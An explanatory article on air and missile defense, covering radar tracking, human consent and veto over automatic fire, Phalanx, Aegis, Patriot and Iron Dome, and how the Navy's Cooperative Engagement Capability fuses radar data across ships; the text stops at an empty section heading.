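# Networked Air Defense and the Limits of Automatic Self-Defense

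## How an air defense decides to fire

Air and missile defense means finding aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. Radars search the sky, and computers turn the echoes into a picture of what is flying where. The weapons include guns, jammers and interceptors, which are missiles fired at incoming threats. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) recounts that the US Navy has run such programs since guided missiles appeared in the 1950s. Computers have gradually taken over much of what sailors once did by hand.

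Once the crew switches on the right mode, the computers on some warships can shoot down a missile that is about to hit the ship without anyone approving the shot. Militaries have long accepted this, largely because the ship defends only itself and has very little time. Newer networks, such as the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability and the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), let one unit use another's radar data to fire at targets it cannot see, in defense of places far away. This raises the question of whether a network may also fire automatically to defend a whole region.

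Three terms describe the size of the area an air defense protects. Point defense protects the shooter itself or a spot close beside it. In area defense, one platform (a single ship, aircraft, vehicle or ground battery) also protects other units or places within reach of its weapons. Theater defense covers the whole region in which one joint command fights, where many units and much friendly and civil air traffic share the sky. According to *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), American destroyers and cruisers with the Aegis combat system can defend themselves and others, while aircraft carriers and amphibious ships can mostly defend only themselves.

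### From the first echo to the last look

Bath divides a warship's air defense equipment into three categories, detect, control and engage. Dividing the process into six steps (detecting, tracking, identifying, assigning a weapon, firing and assessing) makes it easier to see where a person can take part.

Detection is almost entirely automatic. The radar sends out pulses, and its processor looks for echoes that stand out from the background reflections of waves, rain and coastline. The main Aegis radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). People choose where and how the radar searches, and sometimes they know from intelligence that an attack is coming before the radar detects anything.

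A single echo gives a position at one instant. A track is the computer's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. To build one, the software must first work out which echoes come from the same object, then smooth the series of measurements. As Bath describes, heavier smoothing suppresses more measurement noise and allows prediction further into the future, but it responds more slowly when the target swerves. Most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements in several ways for different purposes. An operator watching the display can question a track that looks wrong, but when several objects fly close together, the display may not show that the software has mixed up their echoes.

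A person or the computer then has to identify the object, which may be a missile, an airliner or falling debris. Its speed, height and course give some evidence. So does identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which aircraft show that they are friendly. A correct reply identifies a friend, but no reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since airliners don't carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder. The computer compares all this evidence with a set of rules that officers load beforehand, which navies call doctrine. Among other things, the rules set how much evidence an identification needs. A person may overrule the result if there is time to look at it.

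The next step is weapon assignment, which means choosing which launcher fires at which target. The computer predicts where the target will be, works out which weapons could reach it there, and ranks them by likely effect and by how many rounds remain. It also schedules launchers and radars that several engagements may need at once, and redoes the schedule whenever a new target appears. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, Aegis operators select the weapon. When a ship is in an automatic mode, the software makes that choice too.

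While the missile is still in the launcher, the combat system loads it with a common clock and a common set of coordinates, then ignites the motor. Some interceptors then fly without further input. Others receive updated target data or steering commands by radio until their own seeker, a small sensor in the nose, detects the target and the missile homes in on it. If a person is involved, they usually take a single action just before launch.

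Last, the defender has to find out whether the shot worked. The radar keeps following the target, and the software or an operator judges from its motion whether it still poses a threat. If the result is clear, the defender can save the next round; if the target is still coming, he needs a second shot and the time to take it. Bath gives a simple formula for what further shots are worth. Let P<sub>K</sub> be the chance that one shot destroys its target, N<sub>L</sub> the number of shots possible at each target and N<sub>T</sub> the number of attackers. The chance of stopping all of them is then

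P = [1 − (1 − P<sub>K</sub>)<sup>N<sub>L</sub></sup>]<sup>N<sub>T</sub></sup>

If each shot has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target, firing one shot at each of five attackers stops the whole raid only about 17 percent of the time. Two shots at each raise that to 62 percent, and three to 87 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every shot is independent, while a trick that fools one missile may well fool the next of the same type. This is one reason ships carry a mixture of missiles, guns, jammers and decoys.

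### Tracks that warn and tracks that aim

Guiding an interceptor requires a more accurate track than sounding an alarm. An alarm needs only the target's rough position and heading. An interceptor has to reach the place where the target will be, perhaps 20 seconds later, and in that time an error of 10 metres per second in the estimated velocity grows to a position error of 200 metres. The interceptor's seeker can correct the last part of the error, but only if the track has brought the missile close enough for the seeker to find the target.

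Engineers say a track has fire-control quality when it is accurate and recent enough to guide an interceptor. Bath explains that for most weapons, this requires faster updates, different pulses, higher priority in the radar's schedule or sometimes an additional sensor. A radar doesn't have the capacity to do this for every object in the sky, so it uses little of its capacity on most objects and concentrates on a few.

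The difference is clearest with an older rotating radar. If its antenna takes four seconds to rotate, a missile at 900 metres per second travels 3.6 kilometres between looks, and the radar may need several looks to confirm that the object is real. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes how engineers dealt with this in the Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy developed for carriers and amphibious ships. The software picks out tracks that are getting close but are not yet good enough to fire on, and directs a fire-control radar at them. That radar stays on the target and measures it many times, so the track improves very quickly.

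The same system also keeps a score for whether each track is real, separate from its estimate of how precisely the track gives the position. The score is the logarithm of the average time, in hours, between false tracks of that kind. If a radar produces one false track a day at a given standard of evidence, a new track at that standard starts at log 24, or 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. The ship's automatic weapons may act only on tracks whose score has passed a preset threshold.

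### How late a low missile appears

All of this takes time, and an attacker can leave the defender much less of it by flying low. Radar waves travel nearly straight while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a missile close to the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. Missiles that fly this way, often only a few metres above the waves, are called sea-skimmers.

The distance follows from a right-angled triangle. From an antenna at height h above a sphere of radius R, the line that just touches the surface has a length of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so they reach a little farther than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is larger than it is and using 4/3 of the true radius, as explained in the handbook chapter reproduced in RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*. Putting in the numbers,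 and adding the radar's distance to the horizon to the missile's, gives

d ≈ 4.12 (√h<sub>1</sub> + √h<sub>2</sub>)

where d is in kilometres and the two heights are in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it needs about 31.

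A taller mast helps only modestly, because the distance to the radar horizon grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling the height to 40 metres adds fewer than 8 kilometres, or about 8 seconds of warning against the faster missile. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres could see the same sea-skimmer from about 235 kilometres away, if its beam were strong enough. That extra range is much of the appeal of using another platform's radar.

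The 31 seconds are also a best case, since they assume that the radar finds the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Atmospheric conditions can make detection harder. Prengaman and colleagues report that during sea trials of the Ship Self-Defense System, a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar's energy and carried it far beyond the normal horizon. Echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to come from nearby, and the system had to pick out the two test drones from many false detections.

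The half minute leaves time for two shots if the ship launches 5 seconds after the fast missile appears, its interceptor also averages 900 metres per second, and judging the result and firing again takes 3 seconds. The first interception then happens about 12 kilometres out and the second a little over 4. If the first launch comes 15 seconds later, the ship has time for only one missile shot, which meets the attacker under 5 kilometres away. If that shot misses, the attacker arrives some 5 seconds afterwards. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible, and Prengaman and colleagues give 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual decision.

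### Consent, veto and full automation

The modes of fire differ in the role a person has at the moment of launch. Under consent, the system may find the target, track it and propose a weapon, but it fires only after a person approves the engagement. Under veto, it fires unless a person stops it. Under full automation, it fires and nobody is in a position to stop it. Many writers instead describe a human in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch popularized this scheme, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also sets it out.

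There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but US policy draws similar distinctions based on what the operator does. The governing text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, which includes the consent mode. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The veto mode counts as autonomous, in the "operator-supervised" category. These definitions date from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

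A ship can run different weapons in different modes at the same time. Prengaman and colleagues print a sample of the rules that officers could load into the Ship Self-Defense System. It puts the short-range missile and the close-in gun on automatic but requires approval for the decoys. The missile rule authorizes two rounds at an object that is moving at 500 knots or more (about 257 metres per second) and has given one invalid answer to the coded IFF challenge. The object can be classed as "unknown" and does not have to be identified as hostile. Operators assign such rules to particular sectors around the ship, and can choose a more sensitive setting that fires on weaker evidence if they expect a hard attack. Even with the missile on automatic, then, people have decided in advance what kinds of objects it may fire at and under what conditions.

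The engineers required stronger evidence when no person made the final decision to fire. They accepted one false alert to the crew every 24 hours. They tolerated one mistaken recommendation to fire, which an operator could still refuse, every x hours, where x is classified. For a mistaken automatic launch of self-defense missiles, the limit was one every 100x hours. On the logarithmic score for tracks, the threshold for automatic missile fire is therefore two points higher than the threshold for a recommendation.

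The line between veto and full automation is less firm than the definitions imply, because a stop button gives control only to someone who has time to understand the situation and press it. Prengaman and colleagues concede that a false automatic engagement may leave "little or no time for intervention". In the example above, an alert operator might have a minute to notice that something is wrong when the slower missile is approaching, but only a few seconds with the faster one, even though the ship's mode has the same label in both cases. The clearest instance of full automation is in the Navy's own trials, where the system, aboard an uncrewed test ship, fought off supersonic target missiles.

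## What makes automatic self-defense local

Officers who set a ship's gun to automatic stop approving each shot, but only under narrow conditions. These conditions form the local engagement envelope, which is the space, time and class of targets within which one platform may fire automatically, on its own sensor data, in its own defense. Six bounds define it. The platform uses its own sensor and fires its own weapon. The attack is on the platform itself. There are only seconds to act, and the shooting stays within a small volume of space. A crew is present who can switch the weapon off and who would suffer if it failed.

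Writers on autonomous weapons have noticed several of these features. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries that have or are developing defensive weapons that can fire under human supervision. They add that militaries have used these weapons narrowly, to protect crewed vehicles and bases and to target missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people.

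### Phalanx, the plain case

The Phalanx gun on a warship comes closest to meeting all six bounds. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built missiles in October 1967, navies began looking for a last defense against small, low-flying attackers. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, General Dynamics responded by automating an Army anti-aircraft gun, and the new version went to sea on USS *Coral Sea* in 1980. The six-barrelled gun and its two radars share one mount, which sailors can bolt to any clear piece of deck. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity, cooling water and the ship's heading. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets and checks the results by itself.

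The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it gets a fresh look every two-thirds of a second. It picks up a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), and the software starts a track and applies a simple threat test:

- Is the object getting closer?
- Could it maneuver to hit the ship?
- Is its speed between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust?

If a target passes Phalanx's tests, the second radar locks on at about 5 nautical miles and the gun opens fire at about 2. That radar tracks both the missile and the stream of projectiles, and the computer moves the gun until the two meet. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar, or when a sudden change of speed and course shows that it is breaking up. The gun then turns to the next threat. Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, so a friendly jet flying fast and low toward the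 ship could pass every test.

These distances come from NavWeaps, and other public figures are much shorter. Naval Gazing, an enthusiast's blog, puts detection at around 6,000 yards (5.5 kilometres), opening fire at 2,000 yards (1.8 kilometres), and reaction time to a new target at about 3 seconds. The shorter firing distance fits better with the gun's maximum effective range, which NavWeaps gives as 1,490 metres. If the gun opens fire at 1.8 kilometres on a missile flying at 300 metres per second, the first rounds meet it roughly 1,400 metres from the ship. NavWeaps's longer detection distance may apply to larger or higher targets.

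On either set of figures, a person has very little time to make a manual decision, which typically takes 15 seconds. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 18.5 kilometres in 21 seconds and 5.5 kilometres in 6 seconds. Even at 300 metres per second, it covers 5.5 kilometres in only 18 seconds.

The operator can still choose the mode and stop the gun. According to the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), the gun needs the operator's consent to fire in manual mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it, and a manual override lets the operator break off the engagement. The operator can work from a panel in the ship's combat information center or from another near the gun. The override may come too late to prevent the first burst. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge this limit for supervised weapons in general, but note that the operator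 can still stop the weapon from continuing.

### What each bound limits

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) separates the chance of losing control of an autonomous weapon from the damage it could do before someone corrects it. That damage depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long correction takes, and the weapon's rate of fire, ammunition supply and range. Some of the six bounds make a mistake less likely, and others reduce the damage it would do.

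When each platform uses only its own sensor, one platform's bad track can't mislead another. If a radar mistakes a patch of rain for a missile, only the gun beside it can fire at the rain. The ship also avoids the errors that arise when two platforms disagree about the time or their own positions. Using only local sensors doesn't contain a software mistake, however, because identical weapons probably share the same flaw, as Scharre warns. Manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx systems by 2017, according to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control*.

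Because the system controls only its own weapon, the amount it can fire is limited. A current Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so it runs out of ammunition after about 21 seconds of continuous firing, and sailors then have to reload it. A faulty gun can do a lot of harm in that time, but it can't fire the launchers of the ship next to it.

An attack on the platform itself is easier to recognize than an attack on something else. If an object is flying low and fast toward the ship, its course alone is some evidence of hostility. The ship's software also doesn't have to rank several places by importance, because it protects only the ship.

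Course and speed are still imperfect evidence. The captain of the frigate USS *Stark* told reporters that his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because it might otherwise shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew had put the gun in standby about a minute before the first missile struck. The gun never fired, and 37 sailors died. The captain's worry about friendly aircraft was reasonable, but a gun that is off can't protect a ship when its crew mistakes a hostile aircraft for a harmless one.

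The bound on time works differently because it supplies the reason for automation. It keeps militaries from handing the computer a decision that a person could have made better. If the crew has two minutes to study a track, lack of time no longer justifies leaving them out of the decision.

Short warning also weakens the veto, so much that Bode and Watts call the operator's remaining role in specific targeting decisions "essentially meaningless". That seems too strong for someone who can prevent a second burst, but it is hard to dispute for the first few seconds of an engagement. If they are right about those seconds, the veto can't be what makes Phalanx acceptable, and its acceptability depends mostly on the other bounds.

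Defending only a small volume of space limits who can be in the way. However, a gun can hurt people in a much larger space than it can protect, since Phalanx rounds fly up to 5,500 metres. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes an accident off Kuwait in February 1991. A British destroyer took smoke from a fire ashore as a sign of an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives radars a false target. The frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx on automatic, and the gun locked on to the chaff between the two ships and fired. NavWeaps places the accident during a real missile attack earlier that day and reports that four rounds hit the *Missouri* from about 5 kilometres away, injuring nobody.

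Having a crew present shortens the time a failure can last. Scharre and Horowitz note that people beside the weapon can override its hardware, even if the software has failed or been hacked. A crew that depends on the weapon also has a strong reason to maintain it and learn its faults. But fear for their own lives gives a crew more reason to leave the gun on than to worry about who is behind the target. The *Jarrett*'s sailors would have suffered if their gun had missed a real missile, but when it fired wrongly, the rounds hit another ship.

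A crew's presence does not prevent every wrong shot either. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target, and both aviators ejected. The review board found that the gun was in manual mode and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

### Systems that meet only some of the bounds

Under defined conditions, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot, but they differ a good deal on the six bounds. Public debate often treats automatic air defenses as one class, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, lists these three together because they share that ability. The comparison below counts a ground battery, with its radar, control post and launchers, as one platform, and assumes that it fights alone.

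| Bound | Phalanx on a ship | Aegis ship's long-range missiles | Patriot guarding an airfield | Iron Dome guarding a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on itself | Yes | Only if the rules require it | No | No |
| Seconds to act | Yes | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | Usually |
| Small volume | Yes | No | No | No |
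| Crew present and at risk | Yes | Yes | Present, risk varies | Present, but the town bears most of the risk |

The Aegis ship exceeds the bound on volume because its missiles reach much farther than its close-in gun, Phalanx. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx on a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile. American destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles (13 kilometres) or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A circle 13 kilometres in radius covers about 75 times as much sea as one drawn at Phalanx's effective range, and may contain helicopters, other ships and airliners. The ship's missiles can reach even farther.

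SIPRI reports that the fully automatic mode on Aegis ships is reserved for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. This limit comes from preset rules and the crew's procedures, since the ship's interceptors can also protect other ships. The limit is also harder to apply at a distance. When an incoming missile is two kilometres away, its course leaves little doubt about what it will hit, but at much longer range the same course may lead to the ship, to its neighbor or past both, and someone has to infer the intention behind it.

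People can get that inference badly wrong even with the computer's help. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, as SIPRI recounts, but the officers took it for a fighter descending to attack them and believed they were acting in self-defense. The case shows how much harder it is to judge whether a ship is under attack once its weapons can reach an airliner on its normal route. It is not evidence against automatic fire, because people made the decision to shoot.

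A Patriot battery guarding an airfield does not meet the condition that the attack be on the platform itself, and it also covers a large volume of airspace. The enemy aims at the runway, which may be some distance from the radar and launchers, so the software needs a list of places to protect and must compare each track's predicted path with that list.

Defending an airfield changes identification as well as geometry, because friendly aircraft land there. Every plane on final approach is getting closer and could hit the runway, so it would meet two of Phalanx's three criteria for a threat. Speed distinguishes a landing jet from a ballistic missile, but a cruise missile or drone may fly no faster than the jet. The battery therefore has to rely much more on IFF and flight plans. Patribatteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. SIPRI describes how militaries load the routes of civil and friendly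 aircraft into air defense systems to mark zones where it is safe to fire. The battery still measures the target with its own radar, but some of the information it uses to identify the target comes from outside the battery.

When Israel's Iron Dome guards a town against rockets, it breaks the same two bounds and weakens the one on the crew. Soldiers can switch the battery off, but if it misses, the rocket usually falls on people elsewhere. The bound on time mostly holds. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees toward a town 10 kilometres away is in the air for about 45 seconds, and the battery needs part of that to detect it and work out where it will land.

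That prediction introduces a choice that doesn't arise with Phalanx. According to SIPRI, if a rocket threatens no particular military or civilian asset, the system may suggest letting it fall to save interceptors. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which buildings and fields are worth protecting. But Iron Dome can identify rockets more easily than Patriot can identify aircraft, because no airliner flies like a rocket. Limiting the system to a narrow class of targets can offset some of the difficulty of defending a larger area.

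Engineers made a similar trade when they moved Phalanx ashore. From 2005 the US Army sent a land version, called C-RAM or Centurion, to Iraq to guard bases against rockets and mortar shells. NavWeaps counts more than 30 in the region by 2008. The gun now defended a base instead of itself, and it had help finding targets. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes a fire-control system that uses other Army sensors to detect the shell, predict its path and direct the gun's search.

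In exchange, the designers tightened other limits. The land gun can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship's version can also fire at small boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. The Army's rounds also destroy themselves in flight so live ammunition doesn't fall on people below.

At sea, the Navy has instead expanded the volume. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) reports that SeaRAM puts Phalanx's sensors on a missile launcher and reaches beyond the gun's range. None of these changes required one ship or battery to fire using another's radar data. Militaries had already expanded most of the envelope within single platforms, and reliance on the platform's own sensor and weapon had changed least.

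### Self-defense and three ideas close to it

Because the bounds loosened one at a time, people went on using the old words for new arrangements. Four terms in particular tend to run together:

- **Self-defense** is about who is under attack. The platform fires to save itself.
- **Point defense** is about how small the protected place is.
- **Local defense** is about where the work happens. Sensor, weapon and crew are together, near whatever they protect. (US policy gives the phrase a legal meaning of its own.)
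- **Defensive purpose** is about the aim, which is to stop an attack rather than make one.

A ship's Phalanx fits all four. The land version provides point defense and local defense, but it acts in self-defense only if the whole base counts as the "self". British doctrine seems to count it that way. Bode and Watts quote it as describing how Phalanx can destroy rockets "in self-defence, using self-destruct rounds", which are the rounds the land version fires. This is defensible because the gun's operators live on the base and a rocket could kill them too. The argument is weaker for a Patriot crew several kilometres from the runway, and weaker still for an Iron Dome crew outside the town.

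Point defense, which means protecting one small place, is easy to confuse with the bound on volume, which limits where a system can shoot. An Aegis ship that destroys a missile 13 kilometres away to save itself protects only a small place but shoots across a wide area. To anyone flying nearby, the area it shoots across matters more than the area it protects.

Defensive purpose is the broadest of the four criteria and the one most often used in place of the others. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a committee of the British Parliament, discusses air defenses under the label "defensive autonomous weapon systems". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that dozens of militaries use missile defense systems and that this use is broadly accepted. Both descriptions are fair, but neither sets a limit on size. An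 interceptor launched to protect a capital 500 kilometres away is as defensive in purpose as a burst from Phalanx.

Much of the experience behind that acceptance comes from short-range guns. Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 2,000 close-in systems on the ships of more than 45 countries, and call them the most widely used kind of air defense. The guns' record is a good reason to trust a weapon with the same bounds, but a much weaker reason to trust one that shares only their defensive purpose. The officers on the *Vincennes* also had a defensive purpose, but purpose doesn't affect whether the track is right, who else is in the area or how quickly someone can stop the firing.

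## How the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability shares radar data

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets a ship fire at an aircraft or missile that only another ship's radar can see. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot had all been limited to targets that their own radars could see. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) conceived the system in the early 1970s and took a prototype to sea in 1990, and the Navy made it a formal program in 1992. The laboratory's own account, *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), starts with the problem that an allied force off a hostile coast may have more than 50 sensors spread over thousands of square miles, each with a somewhat different view. A headland may block one ship's radar and a jammer may blind another's, while a third ship sees the target clearly.

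### From one ship's echo to everyone's track

Ships exchanged radar information by radio long before CEC, over tactical data links such as Link 11 and Link 16. Each ship sends finished tracks, smoothed from its radar measurements, and receiving ships can't undo the smoothing. Zinger and Krill point out in *Mountain Top* (1997) that such tracks inevitably lag behind the target and degrade whenever the sending ship's radar loses it for a while. The lag matters most when the target turns. If a missile starts a 5 g turn just after the sender's last update, a track that assumes straight flight is off by about 6 metres after half a second and about 390 metres after four seconds.

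CEC units send the radar measurements themselves. Once a ship has at least a tentative track on an object, it sends each new range, bearing and elevation. It also sends any replies to the coded IFF challenge and, if the radar measures it, the Doppler shift, which gives the object's speed toward or away from the radar.

A radio network called the Data Distribution System carries the radar data. Each unit has an antenna that electronically steers a narrow beam, and at any moment it exchanges data with one other unit, which points its own beam back. The pairs change within a fraction of a second. Each unit calculates the schedule of these pairings itself, using the same algorithm and a cesium clock synchronized with the others to within microseconds. If a path fails, all units compute the same new schedule and relay the data around the gap. The narrow beams and strong transmitters also make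 the link hard to jam, but the horizon still limits its range. Two ships with antennas 20 metres above the water can connect directly up to about 37 kilometres apart. Beyond that, they need another ship or an aircraft as a relay.

On each ship, a computer called the Cooperative Engagement Processor receives measurements from the ship's own sensors and from the other ships. It first converts the other ships' measurements into its own ship's coordinates, an alignment called gridlock. Then it works out which measurements belong to which object and feeds them to a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to accurate sensors. The output is the composite track. Because every ship runs the same calculation on the same data, they all produce the same track with the same track number, and no ship has to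 send its result to the others. If a ship's own radar loses the target for a few seconds, the track continues on the other ships' measurements.

When ships share measurements, they also share errors. If ten ships each produce one false track a day and share everything, every ship has ten a day, which lowers its score by one point on the Ship Self-Defense System's logarithmic scale for tracks. APL's engineers found that a rate of false tracks one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they added more checks in the processor.

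The ships identify objects jointly as well. One designated ship, the net control unit, can enter rules that all the others apply. The rules are based on IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and airways. Every ship therefore gives an object the same label, so a mistaken rule will cause them all to mislabel it.

### What fusion gains and alignment can lose

An example shows why engineers take such care with measurements. Ship A is 50 kilometres west of a target and ship B is 50 kilometres south of it, so their lines of sight cross at right angles. Each radar measures range with a typical error of 20 metres and bearing with an error of 3 milliradians, which at 50 kilometres is 150 metres to either side. Ship A can therefore measure the target's east–west position much more accurately than its north–south position, and the reverse is true for ship B.

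The best way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. The error of the result follows from

1/σ<sup>2</sup> = 1/σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>

In the east–west direction, 1/σ<sup>2</sup> = 1/20<sup>2</sup> + 1/150<sup>2</sup>, so σ ≈ 19.8 metres. The value is the same in the north–south direction, where the ships' errors are swapped.

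| Source | East–west error | North–south error |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A alone | 20 m | 150 m |
| Ship B alone | 150 m | 20 m |
| Both together | 19.8 m | 19.8 m |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ships viewing the target from different angles. If they were side by side, their radars would be least accurate in the same direction, and combining their measurements would only reduce the 150-metre error to about 106 metres.

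The calculation assumes that both ships use exactly the same coordinates. If ship A's heading reference is wrong by 1 milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, its coordinates are slightly rotated. Ship A works in these coordinates because it follows its own missile with its own radar. When it converts ship B's measurements into them, every position rotates around ship A by 1 milliradian, which puts the target, 50 kilometres away, 50 metres too far north or south. The filter gives ship B 98 percent of the weight in the north-south direction, so ship A's composite track moves by 49 metres. The filter's error estimate is still about 20 metres, because the formula doesn't account for the rotation.

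Taking more measurements reduces only the random error. If both radars take 16 independent measurements of the target, that error shrinks from 20 metres to 5 and the track looks more precise, but the 49-metre error remains.

Some alignment errors have little effect on the composite track when both ships see the target. If the ships agree on their coordinates and only ship B's antenna points 1 milliradian off, ship B misplaces the target by 50 metres east or west. The filter gives ship B less than 2 percent of the weight in that direction, so the composite track moves by under a metre. If only ship B sees the target, the track is off by the full 50 metres.

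Gridlock removes such errors by comparing how different ships see the same objects. When every aircraft that ship B reports appears rotated by the same small angle, the likely explanation is a misaligned ship, and the software corrects for it. With the radars above, a single comparison would measure the rotation only to within about 3 milliradians. Reaching 0.1 milliradian (5 metres at 50 kilometres) takes around 900 independent comparisons, such as 45 measurements of each of 20 aircraft. Ships that see few objects in common get fewer comparisons, so they have to rely more on their navigation equipment and on measurements between their CEC antennas.

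### Cueing, engaging on remote and handing over the missile

A ship can use remote data in several ways, and they differ in how much of the engagement it still does itself.

The most modest use of the shared data is cueing, in which the network points a ship's radar in the right direction and the radar then tracks the target on its own. Because the network has already detected an object there, the radar can accept a fainter echo than usual, so it picks up the target at longer range. A rotating radar may need one sweep instead of several. During a 1994 exercise, the cruiser USS *Anzio* detected a test ballistic missile just after launch, and the other ships and a radar ashore acquired it within seconds of receiving *Anzio*'s data.

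A ship engages on remote when it fires at a target using another platform's sensor data, without tracking the target itself. The ship still launches the missile and steers it by radio, but the target's position comes from the other platform's radar.

Most versions of the Navy's Standard Missile-2 (SM-2) have no radar transmitter, so at the end of their flight they home on the reflected energy of an illuminator, a radar pointed at the target. In an ordinary engage-on-remote shot, the firing ship illuminates the target, using the remote data to point its beam. In remote illumination, another unit illuminates the target instead. Zinger and Krill distinguish both from midcourse handover, in which another unit takes over steering the missile in flight. Navy planners studied a version of this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which a carrier aircraft would take control of a long-range missile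 from the cruiser that had launched it.

| Arrangement | Tracks the target | Steers the missile | Provides the final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued engagement | Firing ship, once cued | Firing ship | Firing ship's illuminator or the missile's seeker |
| Engage on remote | Another unit | Firing ship | Firing ship's illuminator or the missile's own radar |
| Remote illumination | Another unit | Firing ship | Another unit's illuminator |
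| Midcourse handover | Another unit | Firing ship, then another unit | The missile's own seeker |

A shot requires more than a good remote track. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes software that helps commanders position their ships so that one can fire using another's radar data. For each pair of ships, it tests 10,201 points on a grid around the shooter. A point counts as engageable only if the provider's radar can hold the target firmly and the shooter's illuminator can point accurately enough with the remote data. Enough of the illuminator's energy must also reach the missile after bouncing off the target, and the missile's seeker must find the target and distinguish it from the background.

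### How much an airborne radar adds

Putting the radar in an aircraft increases its range the most. For a radar at 7,600 metres and a missile 5 metres above the sea, the horizon formula gives a range of 4.12 × (87.2 + 2.2), or about 370 kilometres, compared with 28 kilometres for the ship's own radar. For a missile flying at 900 metres per second, the time before impact increases from 31 seconds to almost seven minutes.

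The usable gain is smaller, partly because a radar can have a clear line of sight to a missile and still fail to detect it. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If a radar can just detect a large aircraft at 370 kilometres, it can detect a missile that reflects a hundredth as much energy only within about 117 kilometres. It also has to distinguish the missile from reflections off the sea.

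The interceptor's range also limits how far away a ship can stop a missile. A hypothetical interceptor might average 900 metres per second and fly up to 150 kilometres. To hit a 300-metre-per-second missile at the edge of that range, the ship has to launch when the missile is 200 kilometres away. If the aircraft detects the missile farther out than that, people have more time to decide, but the interceptor still can't reach it beyond 150 kilometres.

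With SM-2, the illuminator is often what most limits engagement range. If it is about 20 metres above the water, it can't illuminate a sea-skimmer more than 28 kilometres away, the same limit as the ship's radar. Remote data still helps, because the ship can fire before the target comes into view, so that its missile arrives as the target crosses the horizon. Against the fast missile in the earlier example, launching early gives the ship time for a third shot.

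The newer Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) carries its own radar. NAVSEA credits that radar and the missile's longer range for its ability to destroy targets over the horizon. An airborne sensor is so valuable to a surface ship because the missile needs no illuminator on the ship.

The first shipboard CEC sets were too heavy for the Navy's carrier-based radar plane, the E-2C. They weighed about 9,000 pounds (4,100 kilograms), and the plane could take no more than 550 pounds (250 kilograms). The early airborne trials used a larger P-3 patrol plane.

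### The trials

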